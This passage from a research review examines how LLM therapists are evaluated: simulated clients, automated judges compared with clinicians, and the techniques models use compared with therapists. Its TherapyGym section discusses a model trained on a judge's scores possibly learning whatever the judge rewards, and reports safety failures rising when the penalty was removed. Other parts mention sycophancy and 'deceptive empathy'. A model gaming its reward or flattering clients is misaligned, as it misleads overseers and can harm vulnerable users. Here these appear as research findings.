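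The profile and instructions clearly help. But Pombal and colleagues don't report the distance between one psychologist's messages and another's, so it is hard to tell whether 40.5 is close. The map also compares individual messages, and a client whose messages are each realistic can still open up far too fast. The psychologists involved in the project noticed this, and one wrote that the client "often felt too easy to work with" because it shared information quickly and accepted suggestions right away. The human players wrote most of the messages on the map in which a client hesitated over a suggestion or turned it down.

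Wang and colleagues had two psychology professionals chat with 50 of CARE-Bench's simulated clients and rate them from 1 to 7. Clients with only a profile averaged 5.85 for authenticity, and adding rules written by psychologists raised the average by 0.40. The lowest of the six ratings was for challenging the counsellor, at 3.83 without the rules and 4.08 with them. The professionals did not rate real clients' transcripts on the same scale, so there are no scores for real clients to compare these with.

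The clients in both benchmarks therefore seem plausible to professionals but are easier than many real ones. Neither check would reveal the sameness that *The Average Patient* describes, because a rater who reads one believable client at a time has no reason to notice that all 50 have the same symptoms.

### Is a consistent client enough?

Benchmark builders can reply that a simulated client only needs to be consistent. Medical schools examine students with standardised patients, actors trained to present the same case to every candidate, and the exam is fair even though the actors aren't ill. MindEval's fixed set of profiles follows the same principle, and Hoang and colleagues defend their use of acted conversations partly by pointing out that mental health courses already rely on standardised patients.

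Simulated clients can still rank therapists correctly if their faults affect every therapist equally. In an invented example, a model that explores the client's concerns would score 4.0 with real clients, and one that mostly gives advice would score 3.5. If the simulated clients are easier than real ones and add half a point to both scores, the ranking stays the same. But an easy client makes exploration less necessary and advice more successful. If that adds 0.3 to the first model's score and 0.9 to the second's, the second model ranks higher, 4.4 to 4.3, even though it would do worse with real clients.

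Pombal and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5 as the simulated client in MindEval and ranked the same 12 models again. The order stayed the same for 57 of the 66 pairs of models (86%), although the scores shifted. So MindEval's ranking doesn't depend much on which of these two models plays the client. But both had the same instructions and probably a similar readiness to agree, so the ranking could still change with reluctant clients.

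Changing how the client behaves is a harder test. In Zhu and colleagues' smoking study, this change left the pushy counsellor last for quality but reversed the order of the other two. In the study of companion chatbots, it moved some chatbots a few places in the ranking. Large differences between models seem to persist when the client changes, though small differences often do not.

The comparison with medical actors also leaves out that actors respond to how a student treats them. An actor playing a guarded patient will mention his drinking to a student who asks tactfully but not to one who lectures him. He is consistent because he responds to the same approach in the same way, whereas many simulated clients are consistent only in giving everyone the same answers. The ordinary simulated smokers readily gave in to a pushy counsellor, and an actor who did the same would be unsuitable for an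 exam.

Model rankings are the results most likely to hold with realistic clients, provided that the gaps are large and the judge scores what the therapist wrote, not how the client felt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's large lead over the smallest Qwen model on MindEval would probably remain, but its narrow lead over GLM-4.6 might not. Evidence that a model is weak is also fairly reliable. A model that writes ten sentences at a time or doesn't address an obvious contradiction with a cooperative client is unlikely to do better with a hostile one. Good results with cooperative clients, however, don't rule out failure with hostile ones.

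Claims that clients improved aren't justified when the clients are simulated. These studies found that whether the client reports a better mood, fewer symptoms or a commitment to change depends heavily on the instructions it was given and little on what the therapist has just said. This makes even a comparison between two therapists' improvement scores doubtful, and the size of the improvement doesn't show how much a real client would benefit.

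## How far automated judges agree with clinicians

An LLM judge usually scores the transcripts of simulated sessions, and many benchmark papers defend it with a figure for its agreement with clinicians. That figure can measure different things, such as whether the judge ranks sessions in the same order as clinicians or whether it gives similar scores. Suppose clinicians rate three sessions 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. A judge that always gives them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them correctly but scores each one a point too high. A judge that always gives them 4, 3 and 2 has the right average but reverses the ranking. Both judges' scores are perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone is not evidence that a judge's scores or rankings match those of clinicians.

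A developer choosing between two models needs an automated judge that ranks sessions as clinicians do. To claim that a model is good enough for patients, the developer also needs the judge's scores to match those clinicians would give.

### Consistent scores in the wrong order

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested these properties separately on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, generated in April 2024. Claude 3 Opus played all the clients, who had problems at work. The counsellor was GPT-4 Turbo with a minimal instruction, GPT-4 Turbo with a structured prompt, or Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt. The structured prompt required the counsellor to cover the client's concern, goals, past attempts and possible next steps, in that order, and to make two reflections before every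 question.

Fifteen counselling experts rated the transcripts without knowing which counsellor each came from, and each transcript received eight to ten ratings. Four much newer automated judges scored every transcript three times. Experts and judges used the same 1 to 5 scales to rate overall quality and four motivational interviewing skills.

The judges' scores were mostly consistent from run to run. Intraclass correlations between runs were 0.90 to 0.95 for partnership (working with the client as an equal) and 0.51 to 0.82 for overall quality. The table shows average scores for these two ratings.

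| Rater | Overall: GPT-4 Turbo, minimal | Overall: GPT-4 Turbo, structured | Overall: Claude 3 Opus, structured | Partnership: GPT-4 Turbo, minimal | Partnership: GPT-4 Turbo, structured | Partnership: Claude 3 Opus, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 4.42 | 3.72 |
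| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 3.58 |

All four judges rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average. The experts rated GPT-4 Turbo 0.83 points higher with the structured prompt than without it, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 rated it almost half a point lower with it, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated it very slightly lower. A developer who chose a prompt using any of these three judges' overall scores would have picked the one the experts rated worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the order right, but it gave the third counsellor full marks every time, so it could not have scored a better one any higher.

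The same judges, reading the same transcripts, agreed with the experts much more closely on partnership than on the overall rating. All four ranked the minimal prompt last, and Claude Opus 4.8 came within 0.1 of the experts' average for every counsellor. This is probably because the overall rating leaves more room for the judge's own priorities. In explaining their scores, the judges often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress to a plan, while the experts complained that the counsellors were directive and reflected emotions only superficially.

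The least repeatable rating was for "softening sustain talk", which is how a counsellor handles the client's arguments against changing. Correlations between runs fell as low as 0.33, and the experts barely agreed with one another (0.03). The experts also found the clients compliant, so there was little sustain talk to soften. An unrealistic client therefore weakens both the session and the check on the judge.

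On the other four ratings, the correlation for a single expert was still only 0.20 to 0.26. Kiuchi and colleagues deliberately held no training session to align the experts, so some of this is differing interpretation of the scales. Averaging helps. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *n* raters has reliability

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which for nine experts gives about 0.69 to 0.76. That is good enough to compare judges with the panel, though not with any one member of it. Scatter among individual experts also can't explain why every judge's average for overall quality was more than a point higher than the panel's.

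### Measuring order and level separately

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction for single replies in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*. Their dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 counselling messages, each with replies from nine models and one human reply. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated the replies on seven attributes.

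The researchers averaged the ratings for each model and calculated two intraclass correlations. For ranking, the formula is

(*R* − *E*) / (*R* + (*k* − 1)*E*),

where *R* measures how much the models differ, *E* is the unexplained variation and *k* is the number of raters. For level, the denominator has an extra term, *k*(*C* − *E*)/*n*, where *C* measures how far apart the raters' averages are and *n* is the number of models. In their illustration, experts give five sources of replies 2.1, 2.8, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.1, and a judge adds exactly 0.8 to each. Then *E* is 0, *R* is 1.21 and *C* is 1.6, so the judge gets a perfect 1 for ranking and about 0.65 for level.

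The ranges in the table run from the worst of the four real judges to the best.

| Attribute | Ranking | Level | Judge minus experts, in points | Experts' averages for the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
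| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20 to 4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07 to 4.89 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

The difference between how well the judges rank models and how well they score them is clearest for empathy. The judges ranked the models much as the experts did but gave scores that were far too high, so it is safer to conclude from such a judge that model A sounds more empathic than model B than that model A scores 4.7 for empathy. The agreement on ranking is also uncertain, because it is based on nine models and the confidence intervals for empathy have lower bounds between 0.33 and 0.48 and upper bounds above 0.89.

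Badawi and colleagues suggest that the judges did badly on safety and relevance because rating these requires expertise that the judges lack. Another possible explanation for safety is that the models barely differed. The experts gave all nine between 4.46 and 4.96 (last column), so small errors could change their ranking. A test that included some dangerous replies would show whether the judges can recognise them.

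These figures describe averages over hundreds of replies, and averaging cancels most of a judge's random errors. Judges and clinicians agree much less closely on a single reply. GPT-4o's mean squared error for empathy was 1.39, of which 0.67 comes from overrating replies by 0.82 points on average. After correcting for that overrating, its ratings would still typically be off by about 0.85 points on a five-point scale, the square root of the remaining 0.72. Errors of that size hardly affect a ranking based on 1,000 messages, but they matter if a company uses the judge to check replies one at a time.

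### High correlations from easy comparisons

*Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes an animated avatar that delivers acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT. Its automated judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also scores too high but seems to rank well. Eleven mental health professionals, all but one of them licensed, compared ten replies by GPT-5.2 with what real therapists had said at the same points in German-language sessions. The judge gave GPT-5.2 an average of 6.65 out of 7, while the professionals gave it 5.30. For the therapists, the averages were 4.47 from the judge and 3.52 from the professionals. The Spearman rank correlation between the judge's scores and the professionals' was still 0.72 to 0.86, depending on which quality was rated.

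Much of that correlation could arise because the judge and the professionals both prefer GPT-5.2's replies to the therapists'. If both ranked all ten of GPT-5.2's replies above all ten of the therapists' and ordered the replies within each group at random, their rank correlation would still average 0.75. The reported figures are therefore compatible with a judge that can tell the two sources apart but is poor at ranking GPT-5.2's replies against each other. Across the larger set of 320 exchanges, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30, so length alone would often distinguish them. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies may have biased the ratings. If both the judge and the professionals favour length, their agreement is not evidence that longer replies are better.

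Comparing automated judges with clinicians is harder when every session comes from a language model. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven openly available models wrote therapy sessions based on questionnaires from real participants in a German depression study. Two psychotherapists and four LLM judges scored 35 of these sessions, five per model, on nine therapist skills. The LLM judges gave nearly full marks throughout. Scores from two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, correlated moderately with the psychotherapists' scores.

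The judges and the psychotherapists ranked the models quite differently. The judges ranked the sessions by Nvidia's Nemotron second and put those by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in the bottom two. The psychotherapists ranked Nemotron second from last, with 13.2 points out of 18, and Qwen2.5 tied for second, with 15.2. Five sessions per model are too few to tell which ranking is more accurate, but the judges agreed with one another much more than with the psychotherapists. This is a problem for benchmarks that average several judges' scores to make the result more trustworthy, because averaging removes the quirks of each judge but not the preferences they share.

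### Clinicians as the standard

The psychotherapists' ratings in Vu and colleagues' study had an intraclass correlation of only 0.45. If one expert's ratings have that reliability, even a judge that measured the underlying quality perfectly would correlate with that expert at only about 0.67, the square root of 0.45. A fairer test is whether the judge agrees with clinicians as closely as they agree with each other.

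MindEval's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes this test. Four psychologists rated 60 sessions by three models, and Pombal and colleagues compared their ratings with the judge's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put every pair of sessions in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Tau was 0.38 between the judge and the average psychologist, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between individual psychologists. When two models had sessions with the same client, the judge and the average psychologist preferred the same model 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

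Pombal and colleagues call this correlation strong, which overstates it. If the scores are normally distributed, a tau of 0.38 corresponds to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of about 0.56. The judge agrees with psychologists about as well as they agree with each other, but their own agreement is weak. MindEval averages 50 sessions per model, which reduces the effect of random disagreement but not of systematic favouritism. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the judge, 91% of pairs of models kept their order, but GPT-5 ranked its own sessions an average of 1.58 places higher among the 12 models than Claude had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same role, ranked its own slightly lower than Claude had.

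PsychePass avoids the problem of score level because its judge only picks the better of two sessions. Chen and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) above 0.7 between the judge and psychologists. If each session in a pair is equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.7 means the judge and psychologists make the same choice 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, didn't remove the judge's bias towards one position, so they split both sessions into stages and alternated which model came first from stage to stage.

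The table lists the agreement figures. The rows use different statistics, so a higher number does not mean a better judge.

| Benchmark or study | Judge | Statistic | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-Bench | GPT-4o | Agreement coefficient | 0.72 | – |
| MindEval (Pombal and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kendall's tau | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| PsychePass (Chen and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | Cohen's kappa | Above 0.7 | – |
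| CounselBench | Several models | Krippendorff's alpha, for clinicians only | Judges overrated models and missed safety problems | 0.72 to 0.83 |
| MentalAlign-70k (Badawi and colleagues) | Four models | Intraclass correlation for ranking | 0.26 to 0.95 | – |
| SQPsychConv (Vu and colleagues) | Four models | Pearson correlation for the judges, intraclass correlation for clinicians | Moderate for two judges | 0.45 |
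| Mind Companion (Kamber and colleagues) | o3-mini | Spearman correlation | 0.72 to 0.86 | – |
| Japanese study (Kiuchi and colleagues) | Four models | Average gap for the judges, intraclass correlation for clinicians | 0.60 to 1.21 points out of 5 | 0.03 to 0.26 |
| *TherapyGym* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Spearman correlation, averaged over skills | 0.56 | 0.58 |

### TherapyGym: training on the judge's scores

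*TherapyGym*, the last project in the table, tested its judge and then used it to train an LLM therapist. Two CBT practitioners, both of whom co-wrote the paper, rated 116 simulated sessions of ten messages each on all 11 CTRS items. The paper divides each score from 0 to 6 by 6, so 0.5 means 3 out of 6, which it labels satisfactory. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's instructions included examples of each skill, its scores correlated with the practitioners' scores about as well as the practitioners' scores correlated with each other.

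The correlation of 0.56 averages nine items. The researchers dropped two items from the training because the practitioners agreed too little on them. One of these was guided discovery, which measures exploration and had the lowest agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23). The judge still scored this item, and its scores rose from 0.11 to 0.75 after the training, but there is no dependable expert rating to check them against.

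*TherapyGym* also tested the judge on 133 sessions led by human counsellors, of which the dataset's creators had labelled 110 good and 23 poor. The good sessions averaged 0.41 and the poor ones 0.13, or about 2.5 and 0.8 on the original scale. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93, which means the judge would score a randomly chosen good session above a randomly chosen poor one 93% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

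*TherapyGym* describes these as real therapy sessions, but they are the AnnoMI set, which Gong and colleagues treat as performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing. People who demonstrate bad counselling presumably make it easy to recognise. For instance, the judge found inappropriate medical advice in 48% of the poor sessions and 7% of the good ones. An AUC of 0.93 on such material shows that the judge can tell good counselling from glaring mistakes, but not that it can rank two competent models, which requires finer distinctions. The good sessions have a low average partly because motivational interviewing doesn't call for a CBT agenda or homework, and they scored 0.16 and 0.14 on those items.

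The training used about 18,000 sessions between a small model, Qwen3 4B, and simulated patients. The reward was the judge's scores for the nine remaining skills, minus 0.1 for each of four kinds of safety failure. The practitioners then rated 20 sessions from before the training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. Their average CTRS rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57 (0.9 to 3.4 out of 6), and the judge's rose from 0.16 to 0.59. An earlier version of *TherapyGym*, from February 2026, gave the practitioners' averages as 0.10 before training and 0.60 after.

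This is the best evidence in the section that raising a judge's score can also raise clinicians' ratings. It survived several further checks:

- An outside clinician, who rated ten sessions of each kind, scored them 0.19 and 0.69.
- Two other judges, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also preferred the trained model, though they disagreed on level. The same untrained sessions averaged 0.19 with Claude, 0.31 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.44 with o3-mini.
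- Adding CBT jargon to 320 sessions, or simply making the replies longer, did not raise the judge's scores.

The judge was much weaker on safety. The February version reported 99% accuracy on safety labels, but the counts in the later version put its accuracy on crises at 63%. The practitioners found 26 sessions in which the model had failed to address a crisis. The judge caught 21 of them and wrongly flagged 31 of the other 71 sessions. False alarms are better than missed crises, but missing 5 of 26 is still serious. After the training, the judge found crisis failures in 10% of sessions and the practitioners in 20%.

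The size of the penalty is also questionable. One extra point on a single CTRS item was worth 0.17, so the penalty for ignoring a crisis was smaller than the possible gain from, say, setting a slightly better agenda. Larger penalties made training unstable, while removing the penalty raised the average rate of safety failures from 13% to 43% by the judge's count.

### From agreement to recovery

Suppose a benchmark's judge correlates with clinicians at 0.7, which is better than the 0.56 that *TherapyGym* measured. Suppose also that clinicians' ratings correlate with patients' outcomes at 0.28, the figure from research on the alliance in human therapy. Multiplying the two gives a correlation of about 0.20 between the judge and the outcome. But this is correct only if the judge predicts outcomes solely through what clinicians also see. In general, the correlation is

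0.7 × 0.28 + *p* × √(1 − 0.7²) × √(1 − 0.28²) = 0.196 + 0.686*p*.

Here *p* is the partial correlation between the judge's score and the outcome, meaning the correlation between the parts of each that clinicians' ratings don't explain. Agreement studies don't measure *p*, which can range from −1 to 1, so the correlation between judge and outcome can be anything from −0.49 to 0.88.

The extremes are unrealistic, because so much of recovery depends on things that no transcript contains. But *p* doesn't have to be large to matter. At −0.29, the judge's score would be useless for predicting outcomes. This could happen if the judge scored agreement with clients higher than clinicians would, and clients whose therapists constantly agreed with them improved less. At +0.29, the correlation would be about 0.4, twice the simple product. This might happen if the judge detected something that tired human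 raters miss, such as a therapist forgetting late in a long session what the client said earlier.

Closer agreement narrows the range slowly. Even if a judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with clinicians' scores, their correlation with outcomes could still be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.67. The correlation between judge and clinicians would have to exceed 0.96 to guarantee that higher scores go with better outcomes. No judge in the table reaches that level, and clinicians don't reach it with one another.

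Training a model on the judge's score makes *p* more important, because the model may learn whatever the judge rewards, including behavior that clinicians would not reward. In *TherapyGym*'s blind ratings, clinicians also scored the model higher after training, so it did not merely exploit the judge, but these ratings can't show whether patients would recover faster. To estimate *p*, researchers would have to run the judge on sessions with real patients and measure those patients' symptoms afterwards.

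## What models do in session compared with therapists

An overall score doesn't show what a therapist did in the session. Some researchers have studied this directly, either by sorting a model's replies by technique or by asking clinicians to read its sessions and explain what they would have done differently. This is closer to clinical supervision than to a benchmark. These methods can show, for example, that a model offers solutions before asking any questions, but they don't measure whether its clients recover.

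### Chatbots up to 2024 were quick to advise

In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They told each model to act as a professional therapist, then used a GPT-based classifier to label its replies for 13 behaviours, such as reflecting emotions, asking about experiences, problem-solving and normalising (telling clients that their reaction is common). For comparison, the classifier also labelled 259 human sessions of motivational interviewing that other researchers had rated as high or low quality.

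Human therapists asked about clients' experiences 9.9 percentage points more often in good sessions than in poor ones, and problem-solved 9.2 points less often. GPT-4 resembled the therapists in poor sessions on both behaviours. It problem-solved 32 points more often than the average for all human sessions and asked about experiences 14 points less often. It also started planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average therapist. But all four models reflected more than the average therapist, which is typical of good sessions, and mentioned clients' strengths more often than therapists did even in good sessions.

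The classifier made many mistakes, with an average F1 score of 58%, where 100% is perfect. Chiu and colleagues also note that they measured what the models did and when, not how skilfully.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compared how therapists and chatbots replied to the same client messages. The researchers wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each, one about a relationship problem involving both partners' parents and the other about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message. The chatbots included ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the companion apps Pi and Replika, all in their versions of May 1, 2024. Two raters coded the techniques in every reply. The table gives averages per therapist or chatbot over both scenarios.

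| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught or explained something | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the chatbots gave more suggestions only because they wrote far more. They made one suggestion for every 191 words, while the therapists made one for every 131. Length doesn't explain the difference in questions. The chatbots asked for more detail once every 416 words. The therapists asked once every 59, even though the client's next message was already fixed and wouldn't answer them.

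### Fifteen risks, and one that isn't about technique

Clinicians who read whole conversations have found problems that such counts miss. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), seven trained peer counsellors spent 18 months writing CBT prompts for models ranging from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, and tried them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed clinical psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model wrote the counsellor's replies to clients in public transcripts. From both sets of sessions, the researchers identified 15 risks under five themes: lack of contextual understanding, poor collaboration, "deceptive empathy", unfair discrimination, and poor handling of crises.

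Poor collaboration included long replies that left clients little room to direct the session and authoritative statements that reinforced clients' negative beliefs about themselves. The models could also be rigid. In several sessions, one model kept labeling quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, a standard CBT category. Iftikhar and colleagues describe this as high fidelity to the treatment with low clinical flexibility. An adherence scale would give this behavior a high score, although adherence is not significantly associated with outcome in human therapy.

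Deceptive empathy means phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand", which the researchers say create a false sense of emotional connection. Their objection is ethical and applies to any use of such words by a program, though a human counsellor who said the same thing would be showing ordinary good technique. An empathy scale may therefore give credit for a sentence that this framework lists as a violation. Both can be right, because the scale rates the wording, while the framework's objection depends on who or what is speaking.

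The study shows that these problems occur, but not that they are more common with models than with human counsellors. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), by the same group, compared models with human peer counsellors. Scholich and colleagues summarise its finding as complementary strengths, with the models keeping closer to CBT while the peers drifted away from it.

Raters judged a psychiatrist experienced in CBT more skilful than ChatGPT-3.5 in a study reported by Psychiatric News (2025). The psychiatrist and the model each held a 45-minute text session with a role-playing patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the transcripts on the CTRS, and 43% found the psychiatrist very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The panel was large, but it judged only one psychiatrist and one obsolete model.

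### Live sessions scored on the therapists' own scale

The best evidence from live conversations comes from *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues (2026). The clients were 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. Each student had one 30-minute CBT session with a locally hosted chatbot, exchanging 49 messages on average (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). A second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to start each new phase. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale (also called the CTRS), and the researchers compared the scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

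The chatbot averaged 38.1 out of 66 after adjustment, and the human therapists 40.3. The chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40, in 30 of its 65 sessions (46%). The human average is barely above that threshold, so if human scores are spread evenly around their average, nearly half of the human sessions would fall below the threshold too. The chatbot's scores were not significantly different from those in the six most rigorous human studies.

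The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, such as conveying empathy and working collaboratively, but worse on skills specific to CBT, a difference the total scores don't show. It had trouble identifying key beliefs, guiding clients to their own discoveries and fitting its methods to the person. Two of these weaknesses correspond to the CTRS items that assess exploration. A halo effect can't explain the split, because it would have raised or lowered all the scores together. But the raters knew they were rating an AI and may have expected it to be pleasant but shallow, which could explain the split.

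The comparison with human therapists is also indirect, because the human scores came from different raters and clients and mostly from spoken sessions. Herbener told Dolan that similar scores don't mean equal competence in an absolute sense. He also suggested that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for sycophancy, since a therapist sometimes has to challenge a client's beliefs.

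*Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann et al., 2025) found a similar gap between following a treatment and adapting it to the client. Ten psychotherapists evaluated 48 sessions in which a GPT-4o chatbot delivered behavioural activation to simulated young people with depression. The chatbot showed promise in delivering the treatment, but the activity plans it made with clients were not always appropriate for them. As in the Aarhus study, software kept the session on course, in this case by checking that the chatbot had finished each of seven phases before it started the next. Well-structured sessions are therefore partly due to this software, and the same model might do worse without it.

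### When the client pulls away

An alliance rupture is a harder test of a therapist's conduct than a cooperative session. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each containing one or two kinds of rupture from a standard rating manual. Some clients withdrew, for example by giving minimal answers or agreeing without meaning it. Others complained or rejected a suggestion. The models were ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, and Gemini 3 Thinking. Twenty-two mental health experts, from doctoral students to psychologists with decades of experience, each worked through seven of the conversations.

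The models matched the manual's exact label for the rupture 90% to 100% of the time, compared with 56% for the experts, but this gap is weaker evidence of clinical skill than it appears. In one conversation, all seven experts saw a client withdrawing into minimal replies, while the official label was defensiveness, so the label itself may be wrong. Experts who knew the manual also did better, whereas years of clinical experience made no significant difference, so the task partly tests knowledge of the manual.

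Repairing the rupture was harder. For each conversation, every model chose one of the manual's ten strategies and wrote the chatbot's next reply. The experts rated these replies 2.99 out of 5 for effectiveness on average, and the three models did not reliably differ overall. The experts complained most often that the replies moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. They also objected that the models assumed what the client was feeling instead of asking, and one said this kind of validation "might be really off".

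Suppose the man who missed his alarm says "sure, whatever" to the suggestion that he ring his manager. A model might reply that he is clearly in a lot of pain and suggest a smaller step. This sounds caring and adapts the plan, but he may be annoyed that nobody has asked about his morning, rather than in pain. The experts described a slower approach, in which the therapist acknowledges his reaction, asks an open question about it, explains the reason for the suggestion if necessary, and then works out with him what to change.

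Several experts also thought the replies were better than they had expected from AI and a reasonable first step after a rupture. The experts generally didn't find the replies risky or likely to make the rupture worse.

There are two reasons to treat the rating of 2.99 with caution. Nobody rated the experts' own repairs on the same scale, so there is no human score to compare it with. The design also made the models look less flexible than they may be, because a model had to pick one strategy and write one reply, whereas an expert could describe several steps. Lee, Zhong and colleagues found that the experts used all ten strategies, while Gemini chose to change the task or goal in 11 of its 21 replies and ChatGPT validated the client's defensiveness in 10. The complaint about assumed feelings is harder to dismiss, because a model could have asked about the client's feelings in a single reply.

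### More questions than therapists ask

Baldo and colleagues appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in August 2026. Besides the 40 simulated sessions with each model, they had GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the therapist's next turn at successive points in transcripts of human CBT and related therapies. A classifier based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labeled which of the ten moves each turn contained. It agreed with five licensed psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect). The table shows how often seven of the moves occurred. A turn can contain more than one move.

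| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Shared understanding (reflecting, validating, summarising) | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Building a skill in the session | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Planning an action | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Challenge | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
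| Interpretation | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |

The models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists whose sessions they were continuing. They carried on exercises that a therapist had started, but in their own sessions they almost never taught or rehearsed a skill. They challenged clients about as often as the therapists did, which is surprising given CARE-Bench's finding that models avoid confrontation. However, the psychologists agreed poorly on what counts as a challenge (0.34), and the category includes gentle questions about the evidence for a belief.

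One of Baldo and colleagues' examples shows what they mean by too much inquiry. A client had been putting off setting pay rates at work. His therapist began an exercise by asking him to imagine that the deadline had arrived and he had just announced the new rates. At the same point, 16 of the models' 18 replies only asked a question. One asked what was the worst that could happen in terms of what people thought of him. That is a good CBT question because it might bring out an automatic thought, but it falls into the same category, inquiry, as asking how long ago someone got divorced.

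The instructions probably raised the rate. They limited each turn to two sentences and one action (asking a question, reflecting, or proposing a focus), and they allowed a turn to be a single question with no preamble. A human therapist can say "so you felt trapped, and what did you do then?", which counts as both shared understanding and inquiry, but these instructions discouraged a model from combining the two.

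Having the model choose a move by calling a software tool before it replied reduced inquiry in the human sessions from 64.4% to 44.1% and doubled shared understanding to 36.4%. Describing the moves in the prompt had much less effect on the models' overall departure from the human pattern. Baldo and colleagues stress that being closer to that pattern doesn't make a model competent or safe, and they leave the link between moves and clinical outcomes to future work.

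### The value of saying very little

Therapists often give minimal responses such as "uh-huh", "I see" and "that sounds difficult", which show that they are listening and leave the client free to go on. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) reports that these made up about 21% of the counsellors' turns in AnnoMI, the set of spoken demonstrations, and 4% to 5% in two sets of text counselling by people. They were almost absent from four sets of dialogues written by language models. One of those sets, CACTUS, contained three among more than 491,000 counsellor turns.

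Qi then collected 883 moments in Chinese, Japanese and English conversations at which a human counsellor had given a minimal response, such as "I see", and had models write the next reply. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response in Chinese or Japanese, but when told to prefer one while the client was still expressing feelings or experiences, it did so 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese. The test can't show whether the model would avoid minimal responses when they don't suit, because one was suitable at every moment tested and a model that always gave one would have got full marks.

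Training data also made a difference. A Japanese model trained on human counselling conversations gave minimal responses 83% of the time without special instructions, while two Chinese models trained on synthetic conversations almost never did. The Chinese model trained on human data gave them only 13% of the time, so training on human data doesn't guarantee frequent minimal responses.

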